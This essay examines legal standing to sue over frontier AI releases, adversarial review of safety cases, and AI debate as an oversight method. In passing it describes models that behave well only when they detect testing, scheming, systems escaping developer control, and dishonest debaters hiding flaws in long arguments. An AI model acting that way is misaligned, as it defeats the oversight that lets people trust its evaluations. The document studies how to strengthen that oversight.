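In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a federal rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., first rejected the case based on an estimate that each person's annual risk of dying because of the rule was about 1 in 4.2 billion. It then withdrew that opinion and found that the group had standing to sue, based on a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members,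 so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop skin cancer because of the rule. The group later lost the case on other grounds.

Both figures describe the same rule's effects, but the result changed when the court counted illnesses over a lifetime instead of deaths over a year. A plaintiff's choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the underlying danger.

A threshold near 1 in 200,000 helps someone worried about AI less than someone worried about a pesticide, because the deaths from an AI disaster would happen together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people in a country of 330 million. Each resident then faces a 1 in 330,000 chance of death, and a group with half a million members would lose 1.5 of them on average. But there is a 99.99% chance that no member is harmed and a 0.01%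 chance that about 15,000 die. In the pesticide case, skin cancers strike people more or less independently, so some members would very probably fall ill. A judge looking for an injury that is about to happen will find one in the pesticide case but not in the AI case, even though the AI release has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths nationwide.

The parties in the pesticide case could also argue over numerical estimates based on atmospheric science. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating how much one model's release adds to the risk of catastrophe.

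The same court soon became more cautious. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the consumer group Public Citizen argued that a federal standard for tyre-pressure monitors was too weak and would expose the group's members to more accidents. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that plaintiffs who sue over an increased risk of harm must show that the increase is substantial and that the resulting probability of harm is also substantial. The court asked for more evidence, found it inadequate and dismissed the group's claim in 2008.

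Someone suing over an AI release would struggle to meet both requirements at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, which is substantial. But his estimate covers the whole technology over an unstated period, and one release may add very little to that risk. If the plaintiff focuses on a single threat instead, the release might double the risk, but an increase from, for example, one in a million to two in a million would still leave the total tiny.

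*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is more encouraging for outsiders. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts could challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Although climate change affects everyone, the state was losing its own coastline to rising seas, and the majority held that it was enough that regulating cars would slightly reduce the danger. Hunt relied on this case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, which answered that Congress had expressly authorised such challenges to the agency, whereas Hunt had no such statutory right.

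A legislature can therefore make it easier to sue by giving people a right to challenge a decision, although in federal court they would still need a concrete interest of their own. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor California's SB 53 gives the general public such a right. In nuclear licensing, living near the reactor is usually enough to show a concrete interest, but distance doesn't determine who is affected by a model available online.

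### The California suit

Article III does not bind state courts, which apply their own rules on standing. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the four nonprofits want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

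The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and so allows a plaintiff to build a claim on a breach of some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities)
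- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs have avoided two of Hunt's weaknesses. They cite what AI systems have allegedly done as well as what they might do. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face, then describes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also sued five leading developers at once, which partly answers the objection that competitors would carry on, though developers in China and elsewhere still could.

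Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. California voters then limited such suits to people who have suffered an injury and lost money or property. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threat from advancing AI models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients outside its network, and the association's staff spent about 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The court held that this staff time could count as lost money or property, provided that the organisation was responding to a threat to its genuine, existing mission and that its spending was independent of the lawsuit.

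A year later, the US Supreme Court took a narrower view in the mifepristone case. Medical associations had spent money on studies and public campaigns against the FDA's decisions, and the court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The AI companies could urge California's courts to take a similarly narrow view, since the state's law borrows the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law. They could also challenge each plaintiff to show what work it gave up. The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, may be able to point to other work it postponed. The Alliance for Secure AI was set up to campaign about AI, so it may find it harder to show that this campaigning diverted it from other work.

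Moving the case to federal court would probably not end it, because a federal court that finds no standing must normally send such a case back to state court. Even with standing, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies' practices are unlawful, though no statute bans building a more capable model. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November.

### Florida's motion

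A state attorney general can avoid most of these problems. Florida's consumer protection law lets the attorney general sue over unfair or deceptive practices on the public's behalf, without showing that the state itself was injured. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

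OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

Later that month Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, prohibit OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. In effect, a judge would be imposing a licensing requirement on one company. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier cited Altman's own calls for a slowdown and argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order. OpenAI replied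 that it had already paused training its most capable models, a step it had announced on the Friday before the motion, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida may have trouble with its broadest request because its claims centre on how OpenAI marketed and ran an existing product, while the proposed approval requirement concerns models that do not exist yet. Courts normally tailor an injunction to the wrong alleged in the case, so a judge could more easily order OpenAI to stop making a misleading safety claim than to stop developing models.

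Eight other states followed on 14 October, when their attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These states are seeking financial penalties and want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

### Should more people be able to sue?

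Supporters of wider standing argue that nobody else will sue. When a risk falls on everyone, no individual has a special reason to bear the cost of a lawsuit, and attorneys general can decline to act. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in the mifepristone case, saying that some questions belong to the political process even if nobody can bring them to court. It pointed out that the doctors who sued could still take their concerns to the FDA or to Congress. This answer is less convincing for frontier models, because no American agency can approve or refuse a release the way the FDA can with a drug.

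Waiting until harm occurs to sue also makes less sense when the harm could be enormous. The prospect of paying compensation normally gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it and its insurers can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a lawsuit afterwards could neither compensate the victims fully nor deter the company enough.

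Lawsuits can also force disclosure. A plaintiff whose case survives the early motions can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which no uninvited critic can do. OpenAI's records, for example, could confirm or refute Florida's claim that the company suppressed safety warnings. But disclosure may come long after a release, when the developer may have already replaced the model, and judges often keep sensitive documents confidential. Developers can also use lawsuits to seek information from outsiders, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed advocacy groups in 2025.

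Opponents reply that whether to release a powerful technology is a policy question. OpenAI argues that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also told the Hawaii court that Hunt's complaint raised a political question unsuitable for judges, but the court did not decide that point. In 2024, a California federal judge told plaintiffs worried about AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

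A judge hears only from the parties to one case, whereas a legislature can hear from many interests, weigh a model's benefits against its risks and set one rule for every developer. Under Florida's motion, a single state trial judge could halt the development of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Different courts could also make conflicting demands. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so the companies face some plaintiffs who want them to stop and others who object to their slowing down together.

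The policy argument is strongest when a legislature has already considered the question and given the decision to someone else, as Congress did with drugs. It is weaker when no one outside the company has made a decision a judge could defer to. Even then, wider standing would leave courts with questions they are poorly equipped to answer.

### What a judge can test

When a government agency approves a product, a court can review whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its conclusion. The court can send the decision back without ruling on whether the product is safe. Courts cannot review a private developer's sign-off in this way. A developer owes the public an explanation only if a law, a contract or its own public commitments require one.

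Courts are also used to ruling on procedure. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge could interpret the contested wording of OpenAI's framework much as they would interpret a contract. It would be much harder for them to decide whether the model was autonomous.

Courts can also judge whether a company was honest, by comparing what it told the public with what its staff knew at the time. Florida's claims about concealed risks raise this question. Proving those claims would not show that ChatGPT is too dangerous to release, and a company could accurately describe a dangerous model's risks and still release it.

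A judge would find it much harder to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe is acceptably low, or whether a model behaved well in tests only because it detected signs of testing. Expert witnesses can explain the evidence, but they cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. The ban that the nonprofits want in California would also require a court to determine whether a new model was "more capable" than the old one. A model might be better at programming and worse at biology, so someone would have to choose which tests counted. Florida's motion would leave the safety assessment to a third party, but the judge would still have to decide who that party was, what standard it applied and what OpenAI could do if it disagreed with the assessment.

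## Why would an opponent make a safety decision more reliable?

Someone who must argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence of safety and stop once they have enough. This is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for a conclusion already reached and ignoring what contradicts it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists it first among the weaknesses of current practice. An opponent might correct this bias because they have a reason to look for what the safety case's author missed. Engineers learned from accidents how serious the bias can be, and economists have studied for forty years when an opponent helps.

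### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed, probably during air-to-air refuelling, and touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the design flaw behind the fire had existed for decades and that a competent safety case would have caught it.

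The Nimrod did have a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up between 2001 and 2005. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many. The fatal fire hazard was among them, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable".

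QinetiQ, a defence technology company, provided an outside check as independent adviser, but it signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. The fire hazard was already on the manufacturer's list, so a critic could have found it without a new test or an unusual insight. The critic would only have needed a reason to read the list and ask why so much of it was unfinished.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes military safety cases of the time as "self-fulfilling prophesies". Auditors checked whether a safety case had followed the right process, but seldom whether its argument was correct. The crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod best had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed.

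The Nimrod failure is better evidence of the problem than of any adversarial solution. Bias contributed to it, but so did BAE's concealment, rushed work and budget cuts. Haddon-Cave did not propose a formal opponent. He wanted the military to write its own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly.

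### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that it is always possible to produce evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is, and that people interpret evidence to suit the goal they have been set. She advises trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) deliberately adopted this mindset, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

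Leveson's best example is an American missile defence system. Analysts who had no role in promoting the system looked for ways it might launch a missile by accident, and found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, so a safety case based on the reliability of each part would have missed them. This is Leveson's own account of a method she developed, and it doesn't show how many of the scenarios could really have happened.

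An author could also challenge their own argument. Hawkins proposes that the author pause after each step of a safety case to look for challenges, with independent reviewers examining the result later. This costs less than employing an opponent, and it can find problems early enough to change the design. But the author also decides which challenges have been answered. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

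In a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias matters so much, it doesn't cripple the approval of civil aircraft. The American regulator lets certain engineers, including some who work for the manufacturer, approve aircraft designs on its behalf. Aviation's safety record makes this a fair question. One answer is that these engineers check designs against detailed standards that others wrote in advance, which leaves less room for a favourable reading. AI developers have few such standards. Ladkin was also writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which congressional investigators criticised this kind of delegation.

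Leveson's argument also applies to opponents. If people find what they set out to find, someone assigned to show that a model is dangerous will overrate weak signs of danger. An opponent therefore adds a bias in the opposite direction, and the decision improves only if someone can weigh the two sides' evidence.

### When both sides know the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between parties with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties know the facts and can hide evidence, but they can't fake it because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

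Suppose a model's safety is a score *s* from 0 to 10, which the developer knows and can prove. A sceptical regulator assumes the worst about anything the developer leaves out. If the developer proves only that *s* is at least 3, the regulator treats it as 3. A developer whose model scores 7 will therefore prove that it scores 7, and the regulator learns the true score without an opponent.

A credulous regulator assumes a model has an average score of 5 unless someone proves otherwise. A developer whose model scores 3 will therefore keep quiet. But an opponent who also knows the score, and wants the regulator to think less of the model, will prove that it is 3. If the score is 8, the developer will prove it. One side always gains from correcting the regulator, so even a credulous regulator learns the truth. This works only if the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed.

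The formal model fits frontier AI badly because the opponent rarely knows *s*. The developer controls the AI model and its logs and employs most of the experts, so an outsider who suspects that the score is 3 usually can't prove it. Even the developer may not know the score if the AI model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test. A rival developer would have the experts and perhaps a motive to challenge the approval, but it would lack access and might not want to set a strict standard that would apply to its own next model.

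The regulator will also find it harder to be sceptical, because it has to know what evidence the developer could have shown. The developer may have good reasons to withhold some of that evidence, such as preventing instructions for a cyberattack from spreading.

### Who bothers to look

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would make the effort to find it. If a model is available only to selected partners, there may be evidence for opening it to everyone and evidence for withdrawing it. A search for either kind costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If the evidence points only one way, the decision-maker acts on it. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the limited release continues.

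The decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator searched, so can only tie the investigator's pay to the decision. A neutral investigator who was rewarded for leaving things as they are could do nothing and collect the reward, so the reward must depend on the decision changing. Searching one side gives the investigator a chance *x* of earning it. Searching both sides gives a chance of 2*x*(1 − *x*), because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed.

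If *x* is 0.3, the second search raises the investigator's chance of being paid from 30% to 42%. If *x* is 0.6, it lowers the chance from 60% to 48%, so the investigator will look at one side and stop. This is the same behaviour as in a one-sided safety case, but it comes from how the investigator is paid and would happen even if they had no bias.

Two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, avoid this problem because an advocate can't win without searching. One who searches has an *x*(1 − *x*) chance of winning, or 21% when *x* is 0.3. Advocates are also cheaper. At that value of *x*, getting both searches done costs an average of 2*K* with two advocates, compared with 3.5*K* with a neutral investigator.

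At an AI company, many people already have a reason to argue for release, because their work, bonuses or shares depend on it. If the model is right, the company should pay someone to argue against release. But in the model, both advocates are equally able to find evidence. If poor access cuts the challenger's chance of finding evidence from 30% to 5%, the reward needed to make searching worthwhile rises from about 5*K* to about 29*K*. Outside critics of AI models usually get no reward for winning, so they depend on grants, salaries from advocacy groups or their own convictions.

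The case for advocates also weakens if the decision-maker can pay for evidence directly. Software companies already do this with bug bounties, paying for each verified flaw regardless of what they then decide to do. A neutral examiner paid this way has a reason to keep looking. Bounties are much harder to write for flaws in an argument, because someone has to judge whether each one is a flaw.

### What silence reveals

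Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, considered parties who may not know the truth. If a party presents nothing, the arbitrator can't tell whether it has no evidence or is hiding some, but can still learn from the silence by considering which side was more likely to have had the evidence.

In a simplified example, 90 of 100 models are safe and 10 are unsafe. The developer can prove whether its model is safe 90% of the time, and the critic can do so 30% of the time. Each presents evidence only when it helps its own side. Neither presents evidence on 9 of the safe models, because the developer can't prove they are safe, or on 7 of the unsafe ones, because the critic can't prove they are unsafe. When nobody presents evidence, the chance that a model is safe is therefore 9 in 16, or 56%, down from 90% before either side could present evidence.

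Because the developer is much better informed, it makes sense to give it the burden of proof and rule against it when both sides are silent. In the example, this rule wrongly blocks 9 safe models and approves no unsafe ones. A neutral examiner who can establish the truth 60% of the time (the average of the two parties) and approves whatever remains in doubt would block no safe models but approve 4 unsafe ones. The contest is therefore better if approving an unsafe model does more than 2.25 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Shin's own result is stronger, because in his model the adversarial procedure is strictly superior even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

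An earlier version of the paper, Shin (1997), attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's information. This is encouraging for AI, where one side knows far more than the other. A contest can still work when knowledge is unequal, provided the better-informed side has to prove its case, as a developer does in a safety case.

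However, one can infer much less from a developer's silence if the developer may be ignorant or bound to secrecy. If the developer can prove the truth only 40% of the time, a model about which nobody presents evidence has an 89% chance of being safe, barely below the original 90%. That chance is about 88% if the developer has proof 90% of the time but must keep half of it secret. Ruling against silent developers would then block about half of all safe models. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, which suggests that such ignorance is a real problem.

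The critic's evidence also makes no difference in this example once the regulator refuses every model that the developer can't prove safe. An opponent becomes useful when a developer can present evidence that looks like proof but isn't, such as good results on a test that the model recognised as a test. Shin's parties can't do this because their evidence is always genuine, but an AI developer can do it by accident.

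### The case for a neutral examiner

The economist Gordon Tullock, a critic of the American legal system, argued that adversarial trials are wasteful because at least one side is usually spending money to mislead the court. A neutral examiner could spend all the money on finding the truth.

Reviewers can waste time repeating work the developer has already done. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent part of their four person-months working out how the model could cause harm and how critical the system was, because the company had not supplied this analysis. An examiner with the power to demand documents might have asked for it. But the reviewers thought it useful to form their own view of some questions before seeing the developer's, since this protected them from adopting its assumptions.

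Selective evidence may be a bigger problem. Kim, an economist at Yonsei University, studies a system in which litigants seek out and hire expert witnesses who favour their side. If each expert has a 20% chance of reaching a conclusion that suits the client, a client who consults five has a 67% chance of finding at least one who does, and the court never hears about the others. A developer could similarly run many tests and report only the favourable results, and a critic could try a thousand prompts and report only the one alarming answer.

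Parties may also distort evidence as well as select it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2020) models a dispute in which a party can make its evidence look better, but doing so lowers its payoff. At most one side testifies. A party with a strong case testifies and exaggerates it, and nobody testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. The arbiter has to discount the testimony, which requires knowing roughly how much exaggeration to expect.

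The economists Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi answered part of this criticism in 1996. They showed that even a naive jury can reach the right result from selective evidence, because the side that is right can find favourable evidence more cheaply. Suppose each piece of evidence is a coin toss, and one party reports only heads while the other reports only tails. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the party looking for heads needs fewer tosses to find each one, so it reports more of them. When both sides have the same stakes and the same cost per toss, 70% of the reports will be heads, and a jury that counts them gets the right answer.

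The result depends on both sides having equal costs. If the coin is fair but one side can toss it for a fifth of the price, 83% of the reports will favour that side, and the jury will be badly wrong. An AI developer can test its model far more cheaply than an outsider can, so a decision-maker who weighs only the volume of evidence on each side will tend to favour the developer. Giving critics money or access would narrow the cost gap.

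Neutral examination also has a practical record. Reviewing Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson accepts her point about confirmation bias but says that the British and Australian offshore oil regimes already deal with it by having a skilled regulator rigorously challenge each safety case. Wilkinson spent ten years at the British regulator and helped develop its regime, so he is not a detached observer. He also concedes that major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible criticism and also acknowledge that several plausible objections to safety cases remain.

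Wilkinson's regulator is neutral in status but has an adversarial task, which avoids much of the duplication. However, a regulator who starts from the developer's document may gradually adopt the developer's way of thinking, a concern that the System Safety Mailing List discussion attributes to Leveson. An outside opponent is less likely to do this, but also less likely to be fair.

### A worked example

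Invented numbers help show how a challenger affects the two kinds of error. Suppose developers propose to release 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Internal review catches 60 of the unsafe models and passes all 900 safe ones. The developers then approve 940 models, of which 40, or 4.3%, are unsafe.

If a challenger who is independent of the insiders then catches half of the unsafe models they missed, 20 unsafe models remain among 920 approved, or 2.2%. A challenger who shares the insiders' blind spots might catch only a tenth, leaving 36 among 936, or 3.8%, which is barely an improvement.

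The second challenger could easily look better. If they also catch all 60 models that the insiders caught, they detect 64 of the 100 unsafe models, while the independent challenger, who catches half of everything, detects only 50. A developer that compared the two on a set of known faults would probably hire the wrong one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for a leader choosing between an adviser who shares the leader's views but has overlapping information and a more biased adviser with independent information. The biased adviser can be worth consulting because they know things the leader doesn't.

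So far, the challengers have objected only to unsafe models. Suppose the independent challenger also objects to 20% of the sound models, and every objection blocks a release. The challenger still stops 20 unsafe models, but now also stops 180 sound ones, nine for each unsafe one. This is worthwhile if a false approval does more than nine times the harm of a false objection. The share of unsafe models among those approved also rises from 2.2% to 2.7%, because the same 20 unsafe models are approved alongside fewer sound ones.

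If unsafe models are rarer, the challenger stops more sound models for each unsafe one. With 10 unsafe models in 1,000 and the same rates, it stops 2 unsafe models and 198 sound ones, a ratio of 99 to 1.

A judge who rules on the objections can change this a great deal. In the earlier case with 100 unsafe models, the challenger raises 200 objections and only 20 are right. A capable judge who upholds 90% of the good objections and 10% of the bad ones stops 18 unsafe models and 18 sound ones. A judge who can't tell good objections from bad and upholds half of each stops 10 unsafe models and 90 sound ones, the same nine-to-one ratio of wrong to right as in the original objections.

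| Who reviews the 1,000 models | Unsafe models approved | Sound models stopped | Unsafe share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 40 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Insiders and a challenger with the same blind spots | 36 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Insiders and an independent challenger who makes no false objections | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
| Insiders and an independent challenger who objects to 20% of sound models | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
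| The same, with a capable judge | 22 | 18 | 2.4% |
| The same, with a judge who tosses a coin | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |

The example assumes that adding a challenger doesn't change internal review, but it may. Insiders might work harder to avoid embarrassment, or they might relax because someone else will check. If they relaxed and caught only 20 unsafe models instead of 60, the other 80 would reach the independent challenger, who would stop half and let 40 through. The unsafe share would then be back at 4.3%, even if the challenger made no false objections.

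Something like this may have happened with the Nimrod, where BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ could each point to somebody else's signature. The paper *Probative Blindness* warns that safety work that fails to reveal real problems can raise people's confidence far more than their knowledge. A weak challenger can therefore do harm if a decision-maker takes more risk because the model has "passed external review".

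### What an opponent needs

An opponent needs independence, access and a reason to make an effort, and lacking any one can make the others useless. QinetiQ was a separate company and had BAE's reports, but it didn't read them. More access would help an uninvited critic most. An internal red team already has access, but its members may share the training and assumptions of the people who built the model, so it would gain more from recruiting people with other backgrounds, such as accident investigation.

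Even an opponent with all of these advantages needs a judge who can tell a good objection from a bad one. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz divide adversarial justice into a first stage, in which the parties produce information, and a second, in which a court decides. They note that much of the economic literature concentrates on the first. The second stage may be harder for AI. A judge can verify that a document is genuine, but may not be able to tell whether a test result will hold outside the laboratory. Experiments can show how well people make such judgments, including when the two opponents are AI systems.

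The judge in these models also has no side in the dispute, unlike the executives who rule on objections at AI companies. Executives don't want a catastrophe, so a clear demonstration of danger should influence them. But an executive facing a competitor's launch has a strong reason to treat a well-founded but inconclusive doubt as answered.

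## What do experiments show about adversarial procedure?

In an experiment, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and count how often a procedure leads people to it. Nobody can do this for a real release decision. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have compared mock hearings and group decisions with and without an opponent. AI researchers now run similar tests in which two models argue for opposite answers, or one team plants a flaw in a model for another team to find. An opponent often helps, but how much depends on what the opponent knows and whether the judge checks the opponent's claims.

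### Mock trials

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known legal experiments in the early 1970s. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, summarises their argument that adversarial procedure is better at establishing the facts and countering bias, and that people prefer it whichever system their own country uses.

The evidence on bias comes from a 1972 study by Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind. Participants judged whether a man who had injured another in a fight had acted lawfully. The experimenters first showed some of them a series of other cases that led them to expect guilt. Everyone then heard the same facts, either from two opposing advocates or from one neutral presenter. This expectation influenced the verdict less when opposing advocates presented the facts. Half of the facts supported each side, so the case had no correct verdict,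 and the study measured resistance to prejudice but not accuracy.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker studied the investigation that comes before a hearing. Students playing lawyers gathered facts, and the experimenters controlled what share of the facts favoured each side. When most of the facts went against a client, the client's own lawyer searched harder than a neutral investigator did. The decision-maker then saw evidence that looked more evenly balanced than it was. Similarly, if three-quarters of the early evidence suggests that a model is safe, a determined critic could make the question look close. That is useful if the early evidence was misleading, but otherwise it produces false objections.

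People also tend to regard adversarial hearings as fairer. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, 111 male undergraduates believed they faced a charge of wrongdoing and knew they were innocent. After a hearing, the experimenters told each one that he had been found innocent or guilty. Students who had an adversarial hearing thought the verdict fairer, more accurate and less biased. But the experimenters had chosen the verdicts regardless of the hearing, so the hearing could not have made them more accurate. An adversarial approval process for an AI model might likewise win public trust without making the decision more reliable.

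The economists Michael Block and Jeffrey Parker, with Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek, tested accuracy more directly in 2000. They ran mock disputes in which one party knew a damaging fact, and compared questioning by the judge with questioning by the parties. Questioning by the judge uncovered the fact more often when the other party had no idea it existed, while questioning by the parties did better when the other party had some idea what to look for.

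A frontier developer is often like the party with the hidden fact in these experiments. If only its staff know that a test was faulty, an outside critic will not know to ask about it, but an examiner who can question staff and demand records has a better chance of finding out. The critic becomes more useful once a leak, an incident or odd behaviour in the public product provides a clue. However, the experiments used small laboratory disputes that a single fact settled, and the safety of a model seldom depends on a single fact.

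### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan regardless of what they think of it. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found a similar benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Both methods improved on simply taking an expert's advice.

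Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The extra time may be worth it for a safety case, whose weakest point is often an assumption, such as that a day of short tests can predict weeks of autonomous work.

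An assigned critic may be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that she believed came from three other people, though the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference came from how participants reacted to the person making them.

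People who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In a follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the advocate privately held the assigned view.

This is a reason to doubt a review in which a manager asks a loyal colleague to "play the critic". It applies less to a red team, which can bring new evidence as well as arguments. If a red team gets a model to leak a password, the leak is evidence whether or not the team sincerely thought the model was unsafe. Nemeth measured how widely people think, which may not predict how many errors they catch. A company that wants sincere dissent could look for it among staff who already have doubts about a release.

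### How AI debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question before a weaker judge, which can be a person or a less capable model.

Debate relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater argues that a 2,000-line program contains no deliberate security hole, and the other answers that line 840 lets in anyone who types a particular word. The first debater then has to explain line 840, and can show why the accusation is wrong if it is false. The judge, who could never have checked the whole program, needs to understand only that line.

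Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how difficult problems are to solve. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can check answers to problems in a class called NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins from a given position in certain board games, where a full proof would cover an enormous number of moves.

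Real debaters are not perfectly skilled, and an argument can be too long for either of them to check. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with that step 999 times out of 1,000, and the dishonest debater will appear to be right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A long safety case could have the same problem even if everyone involved is honest.

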